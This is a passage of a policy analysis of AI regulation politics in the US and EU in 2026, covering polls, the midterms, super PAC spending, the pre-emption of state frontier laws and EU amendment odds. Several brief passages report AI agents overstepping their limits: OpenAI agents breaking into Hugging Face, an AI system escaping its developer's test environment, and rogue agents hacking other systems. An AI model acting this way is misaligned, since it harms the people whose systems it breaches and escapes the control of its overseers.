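The questions make regulation seem to require little sacrifice from respondents. In Eurobarometer's version the burden falls on developers, and in Gallup's the downside is slower progress. Neither poll tests whether people would accept losing access to a popular chatbot. The AI Policy Institute's question described the standards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative placed all responsibility on users, so the 70-point gap partly reflects the wording. The same poll's comparison of mandatory standards with a ban on systems more powerful than today's is more informative. Voters preferred the standards by 66 to 21 per cent.

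American opponents of strict rules mainly cite competition with China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on a survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority still preferred stricter regulation when the question said that it might cause the US to lose its lead.

Annenberg's question is probably the fairest because it offers a middle answer. Annenberg's poll also found a wider gap between the parties than Gallup's. In it, 53 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats said government had done too little. In Gallup's poll, 79 per cent of Republicans and 88 per cent of Democrats wanted to keep safety rules. Republican voters seem more supportive of keeping rules than of adding new ones, which is encouraging for laws already in force.

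In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters were divided on who should make the rules for AI, though eight in ten wanted a careful approach to it (Balara 2025). In Annenberg's survey, 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead. A politician who wants to override state laws can therefore appeal to a popular preference for federal action without attacking safety rules themselves.

Europeans are less settled on AI than the Eurobarometer figure suggests. Social Europe, an online magazine, reports a nine-country survey in which 41 to 45 per cent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or had no view on AI's merits. Respondents wanted rules rather than bans. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that 79 per cent of EU citizens call digital policy a high or very high priority. Few people tell an interviewer that a serious subject is a low priority,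 so that figure is weak evidence of salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters compared with others. Salience is the better guide to whether voters would punish a party for cutting a rule.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress on 3 November 2026. Many of them had campaigned against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that, according to voter surveys, concerns about AI and data centres contributed to the victory. Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue. The surveys can support either view, depending on the question. The table combines figures that Lundry (2026) compared in *Data Center Doldrums* with an NBC poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

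| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered to the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
| AP Voter Poll | How much AI data centres mattered | About 25% crucial |
| NBC, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centres |
| TrueDot, all respondents | The most important issue in their vote | 3% named data centres, 14th of 15 issues |
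| TrueDot, half the sample | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, the other half | Whether those positions influenced their vote at all and, if so, how much | 33% said they did |

The last two rows come from an experiment. TrueDot randomly split the 1,952 registered voters it polled into two halves and let only one half first say that data centres had not mattered. This made the results differ by 24 points. OpenAI paid for the poll and had an interest in a low figure, but the 3 per cent matches NBC's independent result. The experiment also gives good reason to distrust any survey that asks only how much an issue mattered.

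Other issues mattered more to voters than AI. In NBC's exit poll, about nine in ten voters called government corruption and the cost of living crucial or major issues, and AI and data centres came well below both. In the AP poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). CBS News (2026) attributes the election result mainly to economic frustration, which had helped Donald Trump two years earlier.

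Data centres were part of that frustration because voters linked them to electricity bills. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23 per cent chose higher bills and 15 per cent chose harm from AI. Opposition also crossed party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes an exit poll in which large majorities opposed a data centre in their community. Most opponents voted Democratic, but Republican opponents still mostly voted for their own party.

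Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by four survey researchers, argues that opposition to data centres contributed to the Democrats' win. The researchers' August poll of 1,000 adults found that 65 per cent opposed a local data centre, as did 52 per cent of Republicans. This shows that Democrats could campaign on the issue, but not how many votes it moved. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on the issue among battleground voters, from a poll that the campaign group Climate Power publicised.

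Results for individual candidates are just as hard to interpret. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost rated as AI "boosters" on its scorecard of members' votes and statements. But Republicans generally lean towards supporting data centres, so many who kept their seats probably had similar ratings. Reason reports that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats less to attack.

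In Newsweek's scorecard, the two parties in Congress had similar average positions on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) and Democrats averaged 1.97. Replacing Republicans with Democrats would therefore change Congress's average position on data centres much more than its position on safety testing.

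The midterms may affect the EU's rules too. Social Europe's *The EU's Regulatory Retreat on ESG Risks Reigniting Financial Instability* (2026) describes American pressure against EU digital laws, including the AI Act. Uuk reports that the EU hopes a weakened Trump will make a global agreement on AI easier, though Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress on this would take time. But Trump remains president, and trade threats come mainly from the White House, so European governments have only modest reason to expect less pressure.

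### The Hugging Face breach and the months after it

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, reported on 27 August that OpenAI had traced the breach to unauthorised message boards. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Under Wilson's theory, we would expect champions of regulation to use such an event, and some did.

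Two weeks later Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry and called decisions by OpenAI's leadership "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). In October a German Green cited escaping agents in the European Parliament's debate. In November, while the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen warned that events like the Hugging Face hack were likely to recur.

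So officials were still paying attention about three months after OpenAI's disclosure, but voters are harder to judge. The election surveys asked about data centres, and NBC's exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so we can't tell how many voters had the breach in mind. They had less reason to remember it than a higher electricity bill, since the direct victim was a company most of them had probably never used.

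The victims of the Grok scandal were people whose faces appeared in the images, and the scandal led to the ban on nudification tools. By comparison, the Hugging Face breach created less pressure for a new EU law because the Commission could respond with powers it already had. The breach probably also made the frontier duties harder to attack for a while, because any party that proposed dropping incident reporting that autumn would have had to explain why.

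### Campaign money and the developers behind it

American campaign finance records show that AI developers disagree about binding rules. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and the company's investors, wants lighter rules. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Public First, a rival network, wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

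Leading the Future had raised over $100 million by June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). A month later, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described groups focused on safety as far behind in fundraising. Yet Fortune (2026) reports that "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million by late June, compared with $22 million for "pro-innovation" groups. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, lists a further $65 million in two dormant committees belonging to Meta, but this figure needs checking against the official filings.

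Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on a single race. In that race, Alex Bores, the legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost to another Democrat. A legislator elsewhere could conclude that sponsoring such a law invites expensive opposition. But both sides spent heavily, and Axios warned against treating the result as proof that super PAC spending works.

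The networks then became more cautious. By late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Some of their advertisements made no case about AI. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One told Utah voters that a Democrat had fought Trump's MAGA movement, and another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". If the industry's sponsors had thought lighter rules were popular, they would have had little reason to campaign on something else.

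Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million, and White (2026) finds in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that, in competitive races, most of the money went to losing candidates. About $170 million came from crypto groups, so this is weaker evidence about AI. Chow (2026) also found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories.

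Donors can still benefit from this spending despite these losses. White describes how crypto groups spread small sums across races that their candidates were always going to win, which rewards loyalty and earns access. AI networks that spend mostly in safe seats may gain the same benefits. In client politics, a developer that wants a small change to a definition needs a few friendly legislators more than a popular cause.

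In Europe, companies have mostly argued their case in public letters and meetings. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Mistral signed the Code of Practice the same month. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules but not the duties on general-purpose models. One likely reason is that thousands of firms faced the high-risk rules, while only a handful faced the heavier duties on models.

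### Whether companies defend rules they already follow

Patashnik's theory implies that a company that has paid to comply with a law may defend it, because repeal would waste its investment and help competitors that had waited. The dispute over cutting the EU's sustainability rules is one test of this. In August 2025, investor and campaign groups published a declaration asking the EU to keep the core of the rules. Its 402 signatories included Allianz, IKEA, Nestlé and Nokia. Social Europe explains that some companies had already spent heavily on compliance. BusinessEurope, the EU's largest business lobby, and the German chambers of industry and commerce supported the cuts.

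The prediction was right about how some companies would behave, but the cuts passed anyway. Companies with 250 to 1,000 employees had much to gain from exemption and far outnumbered the signatories. The Parliament's right-wing majority also did not need the signatories' goodwill. Some signatories, such as Allianz and the asset manager Nordea, invest in other companies and use the reports, so they were defending information they wanted as well as money they had spent.

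Frontier developers differ from these companies in two ways. First, nearly every company that a cut to Article 55 would relieve has had to comply since August 2025, so no large group is still waiting for an exemption, apart from newer developers that expect to cross the computing threshold. This should give compliant developers more influence. Second, however, few outsiders use the results of compliance. Developers send their safety reports to the AI Office, and no investor depends on them the way Allianz depends on sustainability reports.

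Compliance costs also affect how hard a company will fight over a safety law. Brookings found that California's law mostly codifies what large developers already claim to do, so repealing it would save them little. Anthropic, which endorsed the law before Governor Newsom signed it, could gain from rules that hold competitors to practices it already follows. It may also believe what it says about the dangers of AI. Either motive would lead it to defend the law, but the commercial one would disappear if Anthropic fell behind and wanted to cut costs.

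### Broad support that few voters act on

In polls, eight in ten people prefer careful regulation of AI. The usual objection is that they choose their representatives based on other issues, such as prices, corruption or immigration. If so, a party could vote to narrow Article 55 and lose almost no voters.

Local ballot results on data centres strengthen the objection. Lundry counted 47 such measures on 3 November, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. That side averaged 81 per cent on measures simply about whether residents wanted data centres, but 51 per cent on measures to approve a procedure, such as a public vote on large developments. Frontier duties are procedures that require tests, reports and security measures at companies far away, and none of them stops a building that voters can see from their homes.

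Politicians also think about voters who are not paying attention yet. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators ask what an opponent could tell voters about a decision later. Legislators are in the most danger when voters can see a harm and trace it to a particular vote. After a disaster, a roll call to delete incident reporting would be easy to trace, but a revised code would be much harder because no elected member votes on it.

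Data centres also show how quickly voters can start to care about an issue. They were practically a non-issue in 2025, according to Reason, but a year later candidates in both parties were running against them. Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertising about them, by Newsweek's count. Those campaigns could point to rising utility bills, and a safety campaign would need an equally visible harm.

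The reply is convincing for open repeal but weak for quiet changes. Even for open repeal, it relies on what legislators fear, because nobody who voted to cut back a frontier law has yet had to defend that vote in an election. The closest case is the primary campaign of Bores, who had written such a law.

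## Judging whether the US Congress could override state frontier laws

Congress could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois even if those states left them unchanged, because the US Constitution ranks federal law above state law. Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress can specify in a bill which state laws the bill displaces. Even if it does not, a court may find that a state law conflicts with a federal one and stop the state from enforcing it.

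Pre-emption weakens a frontier duty only if the federal rule requires less of developers than the state rule did. If Congress barred states from requiring incident reports and required none itself, developers would have less to do, though no state legislator had voted for the cut. Moving the decision from 50 state legislatures to Congress in this way is called arena shifting. If Congress instead replaced New York's 72-hour reporting rule with a 24-hour rule for every frontier developer, the duty would become stronger.

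Congress can also choose whether states may set stricter rules than its own. A federal ceiling forbids them, while a federal floor allows them. If Congress set a 15-day reporting deadline, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

### The votes an override needs

A bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, which is 218 of 435 when everyone votes. In the Senate, 51 of the 100 members can pass a bill, but ending debate takes 60 votes, so most bills need 60. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance.

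Supporters of an override who lack 60 senators can try reconciliation, a procedure that limits Senate debate on a budget bill so that 50 votes plus the vice-president's are enough to pass it. But the Byrd rule lets any senator object to a clause that has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or only an incidental one, and keeping the clause then takes 60 votes. A plain ban on state AI laws doesn't affect the budget. A drafter can make the ban a condition of a federal grant, but a state can then keep its law by refusing the money.

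Supporters can also attach pre-emption to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the one authorising defence spending. That bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate, but many members who dislike one clause will not vote down the whole bill over it. Leaders of both parties negotiate the final text in private, so outsiders may never see a separate vote on the clause. Package deals between the European Parliament and the Council work similarly.

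### Two attempts in 2025 with no federal rules attached

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill, which passed the House 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it. Large technology companies and the White House supported the ban. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed it.

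In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, rewrote the ban as a condition of federal broadband money to satisfy the Byrd rule. He then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's laws on children and musicians. She withdrew her support a day later and moved to remove the ban. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed.

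The 99 votes to strike the ban overstate the opposition to it, because Cruz himself voted to strike it after the compromise collapsed. The small number of defections needed to defeat the ban is more informative. Republicans had 53 senators and no Democratic support, so they could lose only three votes.

In November 2025 House leaders and Donald Trump tried again to override state AI laws, this time through the defence bill. Steve Scalise, the second-ranking House Republican, led the effort. Democrats opposed it, as did some Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. Negotiators left pre-emption out of the text they published in December, so neither chamber voted on it. Republicans needed the votes of at least seven Democratic senators to pass the defence bill, and they were offering no federal safety rules in exchange for overriding the state ones.

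### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself displace a state law. This order told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

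The order needed no votes, so it could not stall as the bills had, but it has achieved less than a statute would. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The statement is about the accuracy of AI, so its argument applies better to laws on discrimination in hiring or lending, such as Colorado's, than to laws on safety tests and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that no court had ruled on it as of late November.

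### States that cut back their own laws

Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, put duties on companies whose AI systems help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026. Then Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled and before the original duties had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

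The lawsuits may have hastened the rewrite, but they can't have caused the first delay, which came four months before the executive order. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and businesses had lobbied against it from the start.

New York weakened a frontier law in the same way. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version that takes effect in January drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Governor Kathy Hochul could demand these changes because she could have vetoed the bill. In exchange, New York gained a regulator that can write detailed rules, so the final law is not weaker on every point.

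Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in both states. An analyst who counts only Republican votes in Congress would miss the risk that laws are weakened under Democratic control, as has already happened twice. Both changes came before the duties applied, as did many of the EU's cuts to environmental rules. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones close to industry practice became law.

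### The June 2026 draft

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says the federal debate changed markedly in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Later proposals paired pre-emption of state laws with federal duties.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June, joined by two more members from each party. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, and admit government-licensed auditors.

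The draft had a wide range of opponents. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, calling pre-emption a "non-starter", and the leaders of two unions giving the bill a "hard no". NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected instead to the audits. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the audits but opposed pre-emption. According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the sponsors' approach, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the pre-emption clause.

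Sources disagreed about which frontier laws the draft Great American AI Act would override. The Washington Examiner reported that Illinois's law would survive. But a question-and-answer sheet from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) listed it with California's and New York's among the laws the draft would "federalize", and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three. The sponsor and the law firm are more reliable on this point. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written", because it displaced so many state laws.

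### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the same six members replaced the draft with a narrower bill. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The override would have no end date, but states could still regulate how people and companies use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

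The five questions for judging any amendment give a mixed result when the bill is compared with the state laws:

| Question | State frontier laws | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Heavier duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years; heaviest above $5 billion and $10 billion | Mixed |
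| What must they do? | Publish a framework and report incidents; yearly audit in Illinois only | The same, with a yearly audit for all large developers and licensed verifiers for the largest | Stronger |
| From when? | California already; the others from January 2027, with Illinois's audit in 2028 | Framework and audit one year after the bill becomes law | Weaker at first |
| Who checks? | State authorities | A new federal under secretary and the US attorney general, with state attorneys general who opt in | Depends on staff |
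| What penalty? | Up to $1 million or $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Stronger |

A violation lasting 30 days could cost a developer $30 million under the bill but no more than $1 million in California. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. None of the three state laws gives a state that power.

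The FRONTIER Act's weak point is its timing. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that pre-emption would start immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to develop. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the federal framework duty would begin on 1 March 2028. California's equivalent, which has applied since January 2026, could lapse for the year in between.

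The word "new" makes even that uncertain. It might mean obligations that a state adopts after the federal law, which would spare California's, or any that go beyond the federal ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three existing laws as the clause's target, so the sponsors evidently meant to override them, but a court would start with the text. Whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas, so California's rules on it would probably survive. That matters because, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protections in the June draft, ARI complains that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

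King supports the bill but points out two gaps in its coverage. Officials could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, even if better training methods made it outdated. Because the test for the largest developers combines revenue with spending, a company that had spent $12 billion before selling anything would not meet it. Under the bill's definitions, such a company would also fall outside the middle tier.

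Narrowing the override won supporters. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, as Trahan's office announced in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. Bullock, who had described the draft as net-negative, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, gave a different reason for supporting it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), citing an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week. The bill went to two House committees, and the House has not voted on it. It will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

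### The Senate draft of September 2026

Senators Cruz, John Thune (the majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were meanwhile negotiating a tougher bill that would also have overridden state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the bill, which was based on aides and a lobbyist. The bill would have put developers of the most capable models under a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of an unsafe model, and the company could have challenged the decision in court.

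The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The senators had published no text by mid-September. At the end of that month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged Congress unlikely to act on AI safety before the elections.

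The talks show that Republican senators who want to override state laws will consider binding duties in return. Sen. Blackburn led the vote against the 2025 ban, but a bill summary from her office proposes federal duties on catastrophic risk and the pre-emption of state rules on that subject for frontier developers. Her 2025 vote is therefore poor evidence that she would defend SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

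### The count from January 2027

Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, the morning after the vote, that Democrats had taken at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to the Associated Press. Democrats already held 47 seats, so they would have at least 54 if they lost none. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) estimated early on that Democrats would have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. The table uses Hashim's higher figures and assumes that every member votes.

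| Measure | Votes needed in the House | Votes needed in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Override without federal duties | 174 Republicans and 44 Democrats | 44 Republicans and 16 Democrats |
| The same, as a grant condition in a budget bill | 174 Republicans and 44 Democrats | 44 Republicans, 6 Democrats and the vice-president |
| Federal duties with a limited override | 218 of the 261 Democrats | 56 Democrats and 4 Republicans |
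| The same, over a presidential veto | 261 Democrats and 29 Republicans | 56 Democrats and 11 Republicans |

With 54 Democratic senators, a bill with federal duties would need six Republicans, or 13 to survive a veto.

The top two rows overstate the Republicans' strength, because members such as Roy oppose pre-emption and Republicans need a Democratic vote to replace each one they lose. Democratic leaders will also decide which bills reach the floor. An override that replaces state laws with nothing, like the one proposed in 2025, therefore has almost no chance in the next Congress. Republicans could still try to add one to a year-end bill before 3 January, but they would need the votes of seven Democratic senators, who can expect better terms if they wait a few weeks.

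The bills in the bottom two rows have a majority in both chambers but face Trump's veto. *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says they face steep odds while he is president because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. It also quotes Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, who thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect because a crisis could build support. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a must-pass bill, a route Republicans tried in 2025.

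Forecasters draw opposite conclusions from the veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono sees an opening for light rules, since nothing heavier could become law. Hashim expects a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower override, in the first months of 2027. He argues that defeat will loosen Trump's hold on Republicans and that AI companies will soften their opposition. Hashim is probably right that Democrats will want more than the July bill, but it is less clear why Trump would sign a tougher one.

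Both sides could gain from a deal. Trump wants fewer state laws but needs Democratic votes to get that, and Democrats want federal duties but can't easily get them without his signature. If talks fail, the state laws stay, so the pressure to compromise falls mainly on those who want them gone. That pressure will grow if more states pass laws. The EU's position in June 2026 was the reverse, when the supporters of cuts had to accept a modest deal before a deadline.

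The terms are likely to depend on whether the federal law only sets a minimum standard (a floor) or also stops states from going further (a ceiling). On 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not yet the full text, of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. The change should please state legislators and safety groups such as ARI, which accepts pre-emption only if it is narrow and conditional, and it makes the bill easier to pass in the House. But it also makes the bill harder to get signed, because it gives developers much less of the uniform national standard that Obernolte and the White House have asked for. A narrow ceiling like the one in July, delayed until the federal duties apply, looks like a more plausible compromise.

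A federal floor also needs a rule for deciding which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law required yearly audits but didn't protect whistleblowers, while California's protected whistleblowers but didn't require audits. A court that compared the laws as a whole might find the federal one stricter and strike down all of California's. If it compared them duty by duty, the federal audit requirement and California's whistleblower protections would both apply.

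## A worked assessment of the EU rules up to 2029

The European elections of June 2029 are a natural end point for assessing the EU's frontier duties. The Parliament normally stops voting about six weeks before an election, so a law weakening the duties would have to pass by about April 2029, which leaves 28 months. Three outcomes need separate estimates: a law that suspends or narrows the duties, softer practice under an unchanged law, and outright repeal. The percentages below are the author's judgement, based on the evidence given alongside each, and another analyst could reasonably choose different figures.

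### The Commission's plans for digital law

The Commission plans to simplify digital law further, but it has not announced any cut to the frontier duties. *The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission* (Sheil, 2026) describes a "deep cleaning" plan from April 2026 that covers twelve policy areas, including digital. The Commission wants to examine these areas in 2026 and 2027, which may lead to new bills or repeals.

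The Commission is also running a digital fitness check, a review of how its digital laws overlap. It expects to publish the results in the first quarter of 2027, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission seeking views on how to further streamline its digital legislative*. In the consultation, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, asked for "proportionate" implementation of the AI Act and a moratorium on new regulation. Meta (2026) called the EU's regulatory framework a primary cause of Europe's digital decline. Consumer organisations and some public bodies said the problem was enforcement, not the laws themselves, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

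The Commission has a reason to keep proposing cuts. It wants to reduce companies' recurring administrative costs by €37.5 billion a year before its mandate ends, and it estimates that its proposals so far would save €22.3 billion, which leaves €15.2 billion to find. Cutting the frontier duties would do little to close that gap, because they fall on a handful of companies.

The economy chapter of the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) promises to look for ways to simplify digital law and proposes a "digital transformation package", but it names no amendment to the AI Act. The introduction lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the year's shocks, alongside Russian attacks and wildfires. Having described AI this way, the Commission would find it awkward to propose fewer safety tests a few months later.

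Ursula von der Leyen's speech to the Parliament in September points the same way. She said Europe could benefit most from frontier technology without developing it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. If the Commission no longer expects European companies to lead at the frontier, it has less reason to relieve them of frontier duties. She also promised to bring the leading developers together to discuss how Europe can support their efforts to "pace the frontier", a phrase from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. This co-operative approach to companies the Commission also has to police matters more for enforcement than for the text of the law.

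The August 2028 evaluation of the AI Office is the only one of the AI Act's two reviews due before the 2029 election, and it leaves enough time for a bill that moves quickly to pass before the vote.

### Trade pressure from the United States

The American government has tied tariffs to EU digital rules more than once. In November 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers that looser digital rules could bring lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. A month later the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target. The Commission still fined X that December under its platform law.

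Most of this pressure concerned platform rules and digital taxes. The frontier duties could become a target too, since most of the companies they cover are American. But some Republicans in Congress have sponsored similar duties, including yearly audits, so it is harder to call the EU's tests a trade barrier than it was in 2025.

Trade pressure is more likely to affect enforcement than legislation. The Commission can't promise Washington an amendment to Article 55, because the Parliament and the Council would have to pass it. But it can decide not to open a case, and outsiders might not learn why.

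### Elections and the Council

| Date | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The Parliament chooses its president and committee chairs for the second half of its term | New chairs could steer AI bills differently |
| Early 2027 | Digital fitness check report | Could recommend changes to the AI Act |
| April–May 2027 | French presidential election | Could change a vote worth 15% of the EU's population |
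| By the end of 2027 | Parliamentary elections in Italy, Spain and Poland | Together these countries have about 32% of the population |
| First half of 2028 | Italy holds the Council presidency | It would lead talks with the Parliament |
| August 2028 | Evaluation of the AI Office | Last realistic occasion for a new bill |
| Early 2029 | German federal election | Probably too late to affect a bill |
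| June 2029 | European elections | End of the period |

France is the most important of these because the National Rally could win the presidency. Marine Le Pen took 41.5 per cent of the vote in the 2022 run-off. Winning the presidency would not by itself change France's vote in the Council, because ministers cast that vote and the National Assembly can bring down their government. A National Rally president would probably call parliamentary elections, and the party would need to do well in them to change France's vote.

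France's vote decides the result when the other opponents of a bill hold between about 20 and 35 per cent of the population. The six governments that failed to stop a farming law in June 2026 had 26.86 per cent. If France had joined them, they would have had about 42 per cent and blocked it. If six governments with a similar share opposed a cut to the frontier duties, the cut would pass if France supported it.

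But Emmanuel Macron, who wanted to scrap the EU's due diligence law, also supports simplification. Replacing one government that favours lighter rules with another would change AI policy less than climate or migration policy.

A political shift in France could have more effect on attempts to tighten the rules than on attempts to weaken them. France, Italy and Poland have about 36 per cent of the EU's population, so with any fourth country they could block a law that strengthened the frontier duties. Giorgia Meloni's party already governs Italy, and Poland's main conservative party could return to power in 2027. If the right won in France and Poland, governments to the right of the European People's Party might be able to stop a new duty but would still lack the votes to remove an existing one.

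### An amending law

This estimate is the chance that the EU will adopt a law before the June 2029 elections that suspends the frontier duties, removes one of them or applies them to fewer developers. Five steps have to happen, and each percentage assumes that the steps above it already have. The last column shows how the final result changes if one step's percentage moves from the bottom to the top of its range and the others stay at their midpoints.

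| Link | Range | Midpoint | Result if only this link moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes a bill amending the AI Act | 55–80% | 67.5% | 5.7–8.3% |
| The bill comes to include a cut to the frontier duties | 25–45% | 35% | 5.0–9.0% |
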